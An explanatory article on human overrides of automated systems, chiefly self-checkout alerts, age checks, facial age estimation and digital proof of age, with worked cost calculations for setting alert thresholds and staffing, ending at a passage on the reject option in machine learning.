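# Human overrides in automated systems: why staff approve exceptions, how the check fails and how to design it

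## What happens when a machine stops and calls for a person

A human override is a person's decision that replaces what an automated system would otherwise have done. Shops, hospitals and public offices run many systems that handle most cases automatically and pass the rest to a member of staff. A till blocks the sale of a bottle of wine until somebody has checked the buyer's age. Prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, and the doctor decides whether to prescribe them anyway. The person's check often takes a few seconds. Whether it is useful depends on what the person can find out in that time and on how many of the day's earlier calls were false alarms.

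Self-checkout is probably the most familiar example. Customers scan and pay for their own goods while an attendant watches several tills. A June 2026 University of Leicester study of 39 retailers found that 54% of transactions in stores with self-checkout now go through the machines. Those transactions make up only 41% of sales, RetailDetail reported, because people with full trolleys still tend to use staffed tills.

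### One transaction at a self-checkout

Tills differ in the details, but take a customer with a loaf of bread, some loose bananas and a bottle of wine.

When a customer scans a loaf of bread at a self-checkout, the till uses the barcode to look up a price and, on many models, an expected weight. The scan doesn't show that the barcode belongs to the item in the customer's hand, so a customer can stick a cheap item's barcode on an expensive one and be charged the lower price. An attendant could tell a loaf from a leg of lamb at a glance, but has no reason to be looking.

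Then the customer puts the bread in the bagging area, which rests on a scale. If the added weight is within some tolerance of the expected weight, the sale continues. If it isn't, the till stops and announces an unexpected item in the bagging area. The till has the two weights but no data about why they differ. The attendant who walks over can see the cause, which may be a jar that the customer never scanned, a handbag, or an item that the customer scanned properly and the scale misjudged. *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2022) surveyed 93 retailers and found that they used weight controls more than any other measure at fixed self-checkouts.

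The bananas have no barcode. The customer puts them on a product scale and picks them from a menu, so the till has a true weight and the customer's word for what lies on the scale. Edwards (2013), in *System and method for performing a security check at a checkout terminal*, a patent that belongs to the till maker NCR, describes the obvious trick: a steak at $8.99 a pound goes through as bananas at $0.99. Edwards's remedy is to compare the weight with a normal range for the product, say half a pound to three pounds for bananas, and to send a warning to the clerk's handheld device when the weight falls outside it. The clerk can then see which till it is, the item, the weight and the normal range, perhaps with a photograph, and can walk over for a proper look or clear the sale from the screen. (A patent shows what a designer had in mind. It doesn't show that any shop runs the thing.)

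When a customer scans wine, the till blocks payment because the product file marks it as age-restricted and the till has no data on who is buying it. On the convenience-store till in Verifone's *Self Checkout User Reference Guide* (2025), the customer can go on scanning other items but cannot reach the payment screen. An asterisk appears beside the wine, a light on a pole flashes red, and the button for that till on the cashier's screen turns red with a beep. From the red light alone, the attendant learns where to go but little else, since the same red also means that a customer has pressed for help. *Self-service checkout terminal having a biometric sensing device*, an older NCR patent by Morrison and Addy, uses two colours, one for help that the customer needs before the sale ends and another for help that cannot wait. An age check can wait until the customer has scanned everything.

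The attendant walks over, logs in, looks at the customer and then checks their face against an identity document, which the till cannot do. *Alcohol licensing* (UK government, 2024) summarises the UK rules, which require anyone who looks under 18 to show a document with a photograph, a date of birth and a hologram or ultraviolet mark. On the till described in Ramoska's *Oracle Retail Xstore Point of Service Self Checkout User Guide* (2025), the attendant enters the birth date and the software calculates the customer's age. If the customer is too young, the attendant can correct a mistyped date or remove the wine from the cart. If the customer is old enough, the block lifts, and later items with the same or a lower age limit go through without another call.

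A typed date looks the same in the system whether the attendant read it off a driving licence or guessed it. A shop with the Verifone till can reduce guessing by requiring a scan of the document for some products. But the shop can also switch on a shortcut that lets a cashier with the right permissions press a bypass button on the main till and answer Yes to one prompt. The red light then turns white, the asterisk disappears, and the customer can pay without anybody walking over. That may be sensible for a regular customer of seventy, but the cashier's screen lists the groceries and doesn't show who is buying them.

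ECR Retail Loss, an industry group, surveyed 6,170 self-checkout attendants at nine large retailers for *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). Age checks came up many times an hour for 62% of them, and 56% reported weight alerts that often. Most (59%) usually worked alone.

### Release and confirmation

The red light and the beep are a flag, or alert, which is the machine's signal that a case needs attention. The stalled wine sale is an exception, a case that the machine does not finish by itself. Flags and exceptions usually occur together, but Edwards's design can also log a small weight mismatch and let the sale continue, which leaves a flag in the records but no exception. Many exceptions involve no suspicion of anyone. For example, the Oracle till also calls staff when it cannot find a barcode in its files, or when a customer tries to buy more of a medicine than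 the shop allows. The reviewer is the person who answers the flag, whatever their job title, such as the attendant or the doctor with the drug warning.

An override is a person's decision that replaces what the machine would otherwise have done. The attendant who clears the wine sale overrides the till, which would never have sold the wine on its own, and Edwards uses the word in this sense. Other fields use it more narrowly. In medicine, overriding an alert means dismissing a warning and continuing with the prescription. In studies of decision aids (software that recommends, say, a price or a diagnosis to a person who then decides), it means departing from the recommendation. Readers who move between these fields have to check what a large number of overrides would mean in each.

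The effect of a reviewer's "yes" also varies. A release lifts a block the machine has set, as when the attendant clears the till. A confirmation approves an action the machine proposes. For example, a shop's camera system may compare every face at the door with a list of people the shop has banned and send possible matches to the manager's phone. If the manager confirms a match, staff ask the person to leave.

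A reviewer who is tired and wants the alert gone will tend to give the quickest answer. At the till, that means clearing every block, so unscanned goods leave the shop and a fifteen-year-old gets wine even though the machine flagged both correctly. With a face match, it means accepting every match, so when the machine is wrong, staff throw out a shopper who merely looks like somebody on the list. An attendant who clears everything overrides the machine every time and a manager who accepts everything never does, but both may be giving their cases no thought.

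Doing nothing also has different consequences in each case. If the manager ignores the face match, the shopper goes on shopping, but if the attendant ignores the block, a customer is stuck at the till, often with a queue behind, and the attendant has to deal with them eventually. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, found that cashiers who felt they were being set against their customers smoothed things over partly by blaming the machine. Blaming the machine is an awkward way to begin searching somebody's bag, so it is easy to see why an attendant might just clear the alert.

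Graham, Crockett and Kokkelenberg, in *Method to Pre-Authorize the Sale of Age Restricted Items at Self-Checkout Systems*, propose checking age in the queue so that the till doesn't have to stop the sale. Staff would look at the customer's card and scan its barcode, and the till would accept that card for a set time, perhaps 15 minutes. The method is meant to save time, but it would also mean that the attendant doesn't have to judge the card while a half-finished sale waits.

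### Hits, misses and false alarms

A machine that flags cases is a detector, and every case it handles ends up in one of four boxes. For a bagging scale that looks for unscanned items, they are these:

| | Customer left an item unscanned | Customer scanned everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Till raises a flag** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Till stays quiet** | Miss | Correct silence |

The attendant is called only for cases in the top row, and isn't alerted when the check misses something or is correctly silent. This may be why people in the same industry disagree about the weight check. The retailers in Beck's survey, mostly from loss-prevention departments, rated it the most effective control they had at fixed self-checkouts. The attendants in the ECR Retail Loss survey, which Beck also ran, rated it among the two least effective of six technologies, though at least 77% still thought it effective.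 Beck suspects that their experience of false alarms explains the lower rating.

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the fault. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the machine raises a flag, and it is the only one of the three that a shop can set directly. On a checkout scale, the threshold is the tolerance, or how far the weight may differ from the expected weight before the till stops.

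Suppose a store handles 10,000 transactions and 200 of them include an unscanned item, a base rate of 2%. (The University of Leicester study found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of transactions.) The scale flags 150 of those 200, but also 490 of the 9,800 in which nothing is wrong. Precision is 150 out of 640, or 23%, so about three of every four trips to a till are unnecessary. If unscanned items were ten times rarer and the scale flagged the same share of each group, precision would drop to about 3%.

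Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms, say from 490 to 98, so the attendant is interrupted less often. Precision rises to about half. But hits also fall, perhaps to 100, and misses, the unscanned items that leave the store, double from 50 to 100.

No tolerance setting avoids this problem, because the weights of faulty and faultless cases overlap. In Edwards's example, the normal range for bananas is half a pound to three pounds. A customer buying five pounds for a party falls outside that range, while a one-pound steak keyed in as bananas falls inside it. Raising the upper limit to six pounds would let the party purchase through, but also five pounds of steak. Lowering it to two pounds would catch more steak, but would also stop a family buying two and a half pounds of bananas.

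Estimating age from faces involves the same trade-off. In a 2024 consultation, the UK government asked where to set the age threshold for technology that estimates a buyer's age and calls a person for anyone who looks younger. Of those who answered, 35% chose age 25, 21% chose age 21 and 16% chose age 18. A threshold of 18 lets through a seventeen-year-old who looks nineteen, while a threshold of 25 would let through very few children but require staff to check a great many adults. In December 2024 the government decided not to allow the technology for alcohol sales for the time being. The ordinary age prompt needs no threshold because it flags every bottle. It therefore flags every under-age buyer who scans the wine as wine, but in a normal supermarket nearly all of its flags must be for adults.

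Cutting both misses and false alarms requires more information, and Edwards adds several kinds. A camera can check whether the item has the colour and shape of a banana. The till can count how often the customer has keyed in the same cheap product, or look up whether this shopper regularly buys five to ten pounds of bananas. The design also narrows the acceptable weight ranges when the attendant is absent or busy, on the reasoning that thieves pick such moments. This is harder to defend because, even if they do, narrower ranges produce more flags just when nobody is free to answer them.

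## Deciding which cases need a person

Changing a threshold changes how often a machine calls for staff, but it doesn't settle which cases need a person. A self-checkout till may show the attendant the same red light for a bottle of wine as for a smudged barcode. The shop can prevent the barcode stops with better printing, but it can't remove the age check on wine, which licensing law requires.

### Six reasons for calling somebody

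A designer can sort exceptions by what the person supplies that the machine lacks. Staff at a till commonly supply six things. For each, the designer can try to remove the cause of the exception, let the customer correct the problem, automate the decision, or leave it to a person.

| Why the till calls somebody | Remove the cause | Let the customer correct it | Automate it | Keep a person for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
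| The law requires a check (alcohol) | Sell the product only at staffed tills | Proof of age on the customer's phone | Age estimated from the face, where the law allows it | Drunk buyers, and adults buying for children |
| The sensor cannot tell (weight mismatch, unreadable barcode, loose produce) | Correct the weights on file; pack and label loose goods | A prompt to scan again | Cameras that recognise products | Items that still don't match |
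| The machine lacks context (damaged goods, disputed price) | Keep shelf labels and till prices in step | A standard reduction to accept or decline | Honour the lower price up to a set sum | Disputes about what happened |
| Someone must have authority or carry the blame (refunds, voids) | Show each price clearly before payment | Let customers delete an item before they pay | Approve small sums | Large sums and repeated requests |
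| A person's presence deters theft | Move expensive goods behind a counter | Not available | Screens that show customers their own faces; exit gates | Watching, greeting and spot checks |
| Nobody worked out how to automate the task (removing a security tag) | Use tags that payment switches off | A tag remover that unlocks after payment | Depends on the task | Whatever is left |

A system can call a person for several of these reasons at once. A weight mismatch at a self-checkout is a sensor problem, but the attendant who comes over also makes theft riskier. If the shop fixes the sensor, it loses the deterrent of those visits.

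Retailers have put more effort into noticing problems than into resolving them. An appendix to Beck's survey lists sixteen controls on losses at fixed self-checkouts (so it leaves out age checks, refunds and voids). Nine are technologies, and the rest concern staff, store layout and closing machines at quiet times. Most of the sixteen either detect problems or deter people from causing them. One alerts staff when a customer scans far more of a product than the average shopper buys, such as four or five packs of onions where two would be typical. The sale would otherwise have gone through, honest or not, so the rule gives the attendant a new kind of exception to deal with. In the same survey, 53% of grocers were trialling or planning systems that spot unscanned goods. Somebody will have to answer those alerts too, unless the till first gives the customer a chance to put things right.

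There is a decent case for giving customers that chance. Beck's respondents attributed 43% of losses at fixed self-checkouts to malice, and the minority who had researched the question put the figure at 41%. If they are about right, most losses come from customer mistakes or system faults, and an on-screen message could recover some of them without an attendant. The message would also warn thieves and give them a second try, so a shop could allow one correction per visit and call the attendant after that.

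Refunds and voids are different because the person approving them may have no information that the machine lacks. A second signature makes it harder for one employee to pocket a refund, and it gives the shop somebody to ask when money is missing. These benefits matter for a large refund, but they hardly justify making a customer wait because they scanned the same yoghurt twice.

A visible attendant can deter theft even if the flag that called them over was false, and a shop counting false alarms can easily overlook this benefit. Grocers and other retailers in Beck's survey both ranked better selection and training of attendants as the second most effective measure, after weight checks, though these rankings were opinions, not measurements. A shop that wants a visible attendant can station one at the self-checkouts. Relying on false alarms to keep attendants walking around is a poor substitute,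 because attendants also learn that the alarms are false.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The last row of the table holds the leftovers. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought leftovers caused much of the trouble with automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where automatic controls handled normal running and an operator took over when something went wrong.

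Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the job. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She conceded that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. The designer also leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody could automate, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting the person who must do them.

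The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and little wobble, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary running did. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retain what they use and learn from seeing results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

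Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called in by an alarm has to act before they understand what is happening.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can write down numbers without taking them in.

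Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in installing an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check its work. She called this an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and more precisely, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide which outcomes are acceptable.

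Her remedies follow from the diagnosis:

- Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop by itself. Where it isn't, as in an aircraft, operators need frequent practice, either by running the process by hand for part of each shift or on a simulator.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover the process.
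- If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.
- Training should teach general strategies, because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen.

She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

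A self-checkout avoids some of these problems. It can stop safely, even if that annoys the customer. Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, and an attendant who clears age checks all day won't forget how. Rare cases are a bigger worry. An attendant who has never worked a staffed till may not know how to handle a disputed multi-buy offer, and one who sees three driving licences a month will be worse at spotting a fake than one who sees thirty a day.

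The impossible task also applies only when the person and the machine judge the same evidence, and in shops they often don't. An attendant who finds a handbag on the bagging scale has evidence that wasn't available to the till, while a manager who sees only the two weights on a screen has no more evidence than the till had. If the reviewer in a "keep a person" case will see nothing that the machine hasn't already used, the review needs some other justification, such as authority or deterrence.

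### Estimating age from a face

An age check involves several jobs. The first is deciding whether the customer looks young enough to need proof of age. Many UK shops follow Challenge 25, a policy of asking anybody who looks under 25, which leaves a margin of seven years above the legal age. The second is checking that the proof is genuine and belongs to the customer. The third is noticing whether the customer is drunk or is buying for a child waiting outside.

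Facial age estimation can do only the first of these jobs. A camera at the till photographs the customer, software trained on faces of known age estimates the customer's age, and the till compares that estimate with the shop's threshold.

Vendors often quote the average error, but it is a poor guide to how often a system is wrong at a particular age threshold. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) puts the average error for teenagers at about three to five years, even for the best algorithms of 2024, and rates the assurance from age estimation as low to medium. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) covers a different use, checking eligibility by age. A model with an average error of 2.94 years wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people at a cut-off of 60, and 11.0% when the rule allowed a margin. A shop therefore needs to know the error rate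 at its own threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures something close to this. In its Challenge 25 test, a false positive is an under-age person whom the algorithm puts at 25 or older, the equivalent of a miss at the till. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reported that in the first results, from 2024, the rates in one category of photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gave the lowest rate by May 2026 as 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. At that rate, about one under-age buyer in sixty would get through. An attendant judging by eye may well do worse, but a fair comparison would need the attendants' miss rate under the same conditions.

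British supermarkets tried the technology in Home Office-approved trials in the first half of 2022. RASG (2023), from the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group, evaluated the trials that four of the group's member retailers ran with software from the British company Yoti. About 99,800 people used the software, some 46% of the customers who bought age-restricted goods other than tobacco through the self-scan areas and lockers in the trials. The retailers identified no under-age sales. Two of them also arranged fifty visits by test buyers aged 18 and 19, and the software referred the buyer for a further check each time.

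The evidence does not fully support RASG's conclusion that the software was more accurate than staff at picking out customers who needed a challenge. The software deleted each photograph immediately, and the evaluation describes no check on the true ages of the people it approved, so a seventeen-year-old who got through would probably have gone unnoticed. The test buyers faced thresholds of 28 and 30, although the trials used settings as low as 25. Even a system that let through one such buyer in twenty would have a roughly 8% chance of catching all fifty. Buyers of 18 or 19 should be harder to catch than younger teenagers, which counts in the software's favour. But the evaluation gives no matching figure for staff, and the Home Office's *Key learning from the trial* (2022) says that none of the programme's nine trials assessed accuracy.

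The trials gave better evidence about practical problems. Sunlight and shop lighting caused failed scans. The cameras' angle excluded customers 1.5 metres tall or shorter, including people in wheelchairs. Two retailers went back to manual checks for five weeks because of a configuration fault. RASG also asked for a remote off switch in case of "another anti-spoofing loophole", which suggests that someone had already found one. Staff workload rose while customers learned the process, then fell.

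The software couldn't detect drunkenness or an adult buying for a child. RASG argued that staff had more time to look out for both once they had fewer ID cards to check, and it reported a marginal increase in refusals of drunk customers, without giving figures. But there is also a risk of missing drunk customers, because the age prompt brings an attendant face to face with every buyer of alcohol. If software approves the sale instead, the attendant isn't called over and has to notice a drunk customer unprompted.

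### Digital proof of age and the law

Digital proof of age replaces the inspection of a physical document. The customer keeps a verified identity in a phone app and either shows a code or taps the phone on a reader. The shop's device receives confirmation that the customer is over 18, but not their name or address. The Home Office announced in *New rules pave the way for businesses to adopt digital proof* that premises in England and Wales could accept such proof for alcohol sales from 15 September 2026. Until then, only physical documents counted.

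To accept digital proof of age for alcohol, a shop needs an agreement with a provider on a government register, and the provider's service must confirm both the customer's age and that the proof belongs to the person presenting it. The law not only permits this automated check but also rules out having staff judge the proof by looking at the phone. The government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) explains in *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) that fake apps and documents have become so easy to make that nobody can tell a genuine one by eye.

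Alcohol sales still need human supervision when customers prove their age digitally. The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) allows digital proof of age at self-checkouts, but not at ones that are "completely unsupervised", because the shop must still refuse drunk customers and people buying for children. Legal responsibility stays with the licence holder, whoever supplied the technology. In the UK government's 2024 consultation, 36% of respondents wanted the law to put more responsibility on providers of faulty equipment, but the government had proposed leaving that to contracts.

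Digital proof of age is now legal but not yet widely used. Biometric Update's *UK pubs can legally accept digital ID for age assurance* counted 46 registered providers in September but found that most premises still lacked the training, partners and equipment to accept it. Some shops' licences list the only forms of identification they may accept, and *Digital age verification now in force* (2026), a briefing by the law firm TLT, warns that these shops must get their licences changed before accepting digital ID. The software firm Henderson Technology scheduled a pilot for 1 December 2026 at 18 Roadchef sites and five forecourt shops. Customers may also need persuading, since most of the 2022 trials of identity apps had very low take-up.

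The law in England and Wales still excludes age estimation for alcohol. Before the UK government decided this in 2024, 56% of respondents to its consultation favoured allowing age assurance technology, but 68% wanted a person to make the final decision whenever the technology suggested that a buyer might be under age. The government said it decided this because it had no framework of standards for the technology. Biometric Update's *UK pubs to accept digital ID for age assurance by Christmas 2025* reported that Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, called the decision a mistake and pointed to the supermarket trials. OfDIA repeated in August 2026 that licence holders may not use age estimation even for testing.

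McConvey (2026), in *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices to help retailers*, reported that same month that police in Cumbria and Lancashire were giving age-estimation devices to businesses that had failed test purchases. Not everyone involved seems to know that OfDIA's wording bars age estimation from supporting alcohol sales at all, even when a device only advises a cashier whom to challenge.

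Two shops in Scotland, which has its own licensing law, have connected the same make of device to their tills, according to Biometric Update's *Retailers build age checks into checkout systems*. The old tills prompted staff to check age for every restricted product. The new ones hold the sale only if the software estimates that the shopper is under 25, until the shopper shows identification or a manager overrides it. The shops had first tried the device as a separate unit, which left staff to act on doubtful results and so did not reduce confrontations. The manufacturer reports fewer disputes since the device was linked to the till. That is plausible, because a cashier can point to the screen, but RASG found no perceivable effect on staff safety in the supermarket trials.

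In the European Union, each member state sets its own drinking age and decides how shops must check it. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet can prove that its holder is over a given age, but national law determines whether a shop may rely on it to sell beer. In the United States, the states regulate alcohol sales, and California removes the need for staff to approve alcohol sales at customer-operated checkouts by banning those sales. For tobacco, a federal rule has since September 2024 required retailers to check photo identification for anyone under 30, although the legal age is 21.

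### Automatic services with unseen staff

A company can also keep the person but move them out of the customer's sight. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out the bill, so shoppers can take goods from the shelves and leave, with no till and no attendant to call. Expansion was slow from the start. Beck noted in 2022 that Amazon had opened about 30 of these shops in four years, a pace at which its reported goal of 3,000 would take 400 years.

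In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales made through Amazon's Just Walk Out system in 2022, against an internal target of 50, and that more than 1,000 workers in India were involved. Amazon called the account inaccurate. It said these workers mainly labelled video to improve the software, and confirmed purchases in only a small minority of visits, when the system could not determine what a shopper had taken.

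The two accounts may be counting different things. Labelling a recording to train the software doesn't change the shopper's bill, whereas a person who decides whether the shopper took one sandwich or two is handling an exception, just as an attendant does. Amazon did not publish how often people made such decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how automatic the service was. Amazon removed the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets in 2024 and announced in January 2026 that it would close all its Fresh and Go shops. It still supplies Just Walk Out to other businesses, such as stadiums and hospitals.

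Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that, according to the company's own securities filings, off-site workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Restaurants could still save labour this way, but some of the work was moving to people in other countries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in January 2025 that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed a person. Presto had also not disclosed that the speech recognition in its earlier units belonged to another firm. The commission ordered Presto to stop such violations and imposed no fine.

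Staff who work remotely, out of customers' sight, face the same difficult exceptions with less evidence. A worker listening from another continent can replay a mumbled order but can't lean out of the window to ask which burger the driver meant. Taco Bell had automated voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs when it told *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025 that it was rethinking where to use it. Its digital chief thought staff might do better at very busy restaurants with long queues, and planned to advise each restaurant on when to use the system and when to step in.

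## Setting the alert threshold and the number of staff

A shop that wants attendants to deal with unscanned goods must choose how strong the evidence should be before the till calls one. The right level depends on how much money the shop loses on an unscanned item and how much staff and customer time a visit takes up, which rises with the number of customers already waiting.

### What self-checkout errors cost

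Matt Hopkins, the criminologist who led the University of Leicester study of 39 retailers, gives average costs for the common errors in his *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*. A missed scan costs the shop €2.50. Picking the wrong product from the menu costs €1.50 and happens in about 0.2% of transactions. A walkaway, in which the customer leaves without paying for anything, costs €88.

At the study's rates of 1% to 4.8%, missed scans would cost a shop between €250 and €1,200 over 10,000 transactions, and menu errors about €30. Nine walkaways would cost almost €800. ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem*, a November 2025 survey of 18 retailers, found that the few who measured walkaways against self-checkout sales typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7%. Assuming an average basket of €20, that means 7 to 16 walkaways in 10,000 transactions, so walkaways may cost a shop as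 much as missed scans. Several retailers admitted they had no reliable data.

Many walkaways begin with a contactless payment that fails without the customer noticing. Convenience Store reported that most missed-scan detectors cannot catch walkaways because their makers designed them for a different problem. In ECR Retail Loss's 2022 survey of attendants, 90% thought an alert for non-payment would be effective, the highest score of six technologies. One attendant complained that customers have been gone for a few minutes by the time tills display a prompt asking whether they want to continue.

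Hopkins also collected results for several controls. Walkaways fell by 28% at one retailer after it installed exit gates, and The Grocer reported that store losses there fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points over 12 months. Monitors that show customers their own image cut losses by 12%, and missed-scan detection cut them by 9%. When an on-screen prompt asked customers to check or rescan an item, they corrected the error in more than 80% of cases. Missed-scan detection cut losses by much less than 80% because a detector can prompt only for items it notices and does nothing about walkaways.

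None of these percentages includes the cost of the control. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) noted that the study called for better return-on-investment analysis. Vendors claim larger effects than the retailers measured. When Scandit (2026) announced a camera system in September, it said the system recovers or deters more than 75% of self-checkout losses, about eight times the effect in Hopkins's study. Scandit's product also covers abandoned transactions, which explains some of the difference, but a buyer should ask whose losses the 75% refers to.

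### When a call is worth making

Suppose a store handles 10,000 transactions and 3% of them include a missed scan, a rate within the study's range. Assume its camera system catches 80% of the missed scans and wrongly flags 5% of the other transactions. The system raises 240 true flags and 485 false ones, so its precision is 33%.

Whether 33% is good enough depends on three amounts of money. Let L be the loss that an attendant's visit prevents when an item is unscanned, c the cost of the attendant's time, and a the cost of stopping a customer who has done nothing wrong. This last cost includes the customer's time and annoyance, and a small chance that they shop elsewhere next week.

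Now take a single transaction in which the probability of a missed scan is p. The visit costs c whatever the attendant finds. With probability p it saves L, and with probability 1 − p it costs a further a. Calling the attendant pays if

pL > c + (1 − p)a

and moving the terms with p to one side gives the rule:

p > (c + a) / (L + a)

Suppose a visit takes 45 seconds and an attendant costs €18 an hour, so c is €0.225. If L is €2.50 and a is €1, the cut-off is 1.225 divided by 3.50, or 35%. If the shop ignores honest customers' annoyance, a is zero and the cut-off drops to 9%. At 9%, the attendant would visit about eleven customers to find one missed yoghurt.

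So the answer depends heavily on *a*, which is the hardest of the three to measure, but retailers have still had to guess at it. ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) found that some had switched off weight checks because of their effect on customers. In one case study, stores with self-checkout but no weight checks lost 147% more than stores without self-checkout. A retailer that knows this and still leaves weight checks off must think that false alarms cost it a lot.

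The size of the loss matters as much. With the same 45-second visit, the cut-offs for the three errors are:

| Error | Loss prevented | Cut-off if a = €0 | Cut-off if a = €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product chosen | €1.50 | 15% | 49% |
| Missed scan | €2.50 | 9% | 35% |
| Walkaway | €88 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Using one threshold for every kind of alert is therefore a mistake. Staff should respond to quite weak signs of a walkaway, even though stopping a paying customer at the door is more insulting than checking a bag at the till. Even if each paying customer stopped cost the shop €10, the cut-off would be only about 10%. To make the approach less insulting, some retailers in the walkaway survey have attendants ask, "Would you like a receipt?" This reminds customers whose card failed without accusing those who have paid.

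L is the loss that the visit prevents, which may be less than the loss that occurred. If attendants find only half of the unscanned items they look for, L falls to €1.25 and the cut-off rises to 54%. Quick checks can miss many errors. The 2018 report looked at audits of customers who scan goods with a handheld device as they shop. Staff found an error in 2.88% of baskets when they rescanned a few items, while staff at one company who rescanned everything found one in 43.4%. The two sets of audits covered different customers, so the gap doesn't measure only what partial checks miss. But a member of staff who rescans five items out of thirty will miss the error in most baskets that contain only one.

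A visit may also deter the next thief, and if a shop can estimate the value of that deterrence in money, it should subtract it from c. The rule doesn't apply to age checks, because the law requires them.

### Why average precision misleads

The 35% cut-off applies to each case's own probability. The camera system in the example has a precision of 33%, just below the cut-off, but that figure is an average over cases that may differ greatly, so it is not enough reason for the shop to switch the system off.

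Suppose that 225 of the 725 flags rest on strong evidence, such as a clear view of a customer bagging a whole chicken that never reached the scanner. In these cases the probability of a missed scan is 80%. The other 500 rest on weak evidence, perhaps a hand that hid the item, and their probability is 12%. With a at €1, the sums come out like this:

| Evidence | True flags | False flags | Gain or loss from sending an attendant |
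|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 180 | 45 | +€354 |
| Weak | 60 | 440 | −€402 |
| All flags | 240 | 485 | −€48 |

The shop loses €48 if it sends an attendant to every flag but makes €354 if it sends one only to the strong cases, so it should keep the system and raise the threshold. Even a system that is right 60% of the time may produce a batch of flags that nobody should answer, which is hard to notice because the easy cases raise the average.

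To choose a threshold, a manager can ask the supplier what share of flags were right at each level of suspicion, especially around the cut-off. A single figure for overall precision won't show where to set the threshold.

### Asking the customer first

An on-screen prompt needs no attendant and delays an honest customer by a few seconds. If that delay costs the shop five cents (again an assumed figure), the rule gives a cut-off of about 2%. A till can therefore show a prompt when the evidence is much too weak to justify sending an attendant, though customers who see a prompt on every trip will presumably learn to dismiss it.

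Suppose each of the 725 flags prompts the customer before anybody calls an attendant, and 80% of the customers who missed an item then scan it. The prompt settles 192 of the 240 true cases and recovers €480 without any staff time. It settles none of the 485 false cases, because those customers have nothing to correct. If the till then calls an attendant for everyone who made no correction, it makes 533 calls, 48 of them for a missed item. Precision among the cases left to staff falls from 33% to 9%.

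The camera system is as accurate as it was before the prompts. The prompts have removed most of the cases in which an attendant would have found something, but only a quarter of the attendants' work. If a shop adds prompts and then asks attendants how the system is doing, they may say it has got much worse. They are right about the calls they receive, because ten out of eleven are now false alarms. That many false alarms also makes attendants less careful when a call is real.

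The shop can avoid this by recalculating the probability after the prompt. Among the strong cases, 36 true flags and 45 false ones remain, so the probability is 44%, still above the 35% cut-off. Among the weak cases, 12 true flags and 440 false ones remain, so the probability is under 3%. The till should prompt in both groups but call an attendant only for the strong one, which reduces the number of calls from 533 to 81.

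Those 81 calls gain the shop only about €27, compared with €480 from the prompts. The €27 is probably too low, because it is based on a value of €2.50 for every item. People who ignore a prompt are more likely to be stealing, and thieves have little reason to choose cheap items. If each item is worth €10, the cut-off falls to 11%.

The example applies the reported 80% only to customers who had really missed something. The Grocer described the figure as the share of cases in which customers corrected themselves after the prompt appeared. If those cases include false alarms, the retailers' detectors must be right at least four times in five, far more often than the detector in this example. Some customers may also respond to a mistaken prompt by scanning an item twice, and a shop that counts this as a success has overcharged them.

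Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that most self-checkout loss comes from ordinary people making everyday mistakes. Shoppers' responses to the prompts cannot prove this, because a thief can also scan the item and pretend to have missed it by accident. The retailers in Hopkins's study estimated that theft accounts for anywhere from 6% to 80% of losses. The correction rate also may not last. Convenience Store reported that some of these retailers expect shoppers to adapt by switching barcodes, stacking products to hide some from the camera or finding ways to make payments fail.

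### The reject option and learning to defer

Machine learning researchers have studied the same choice for more than fifty years. They call it the reject option, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) pass a case to somebody instead of classifying it. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970.

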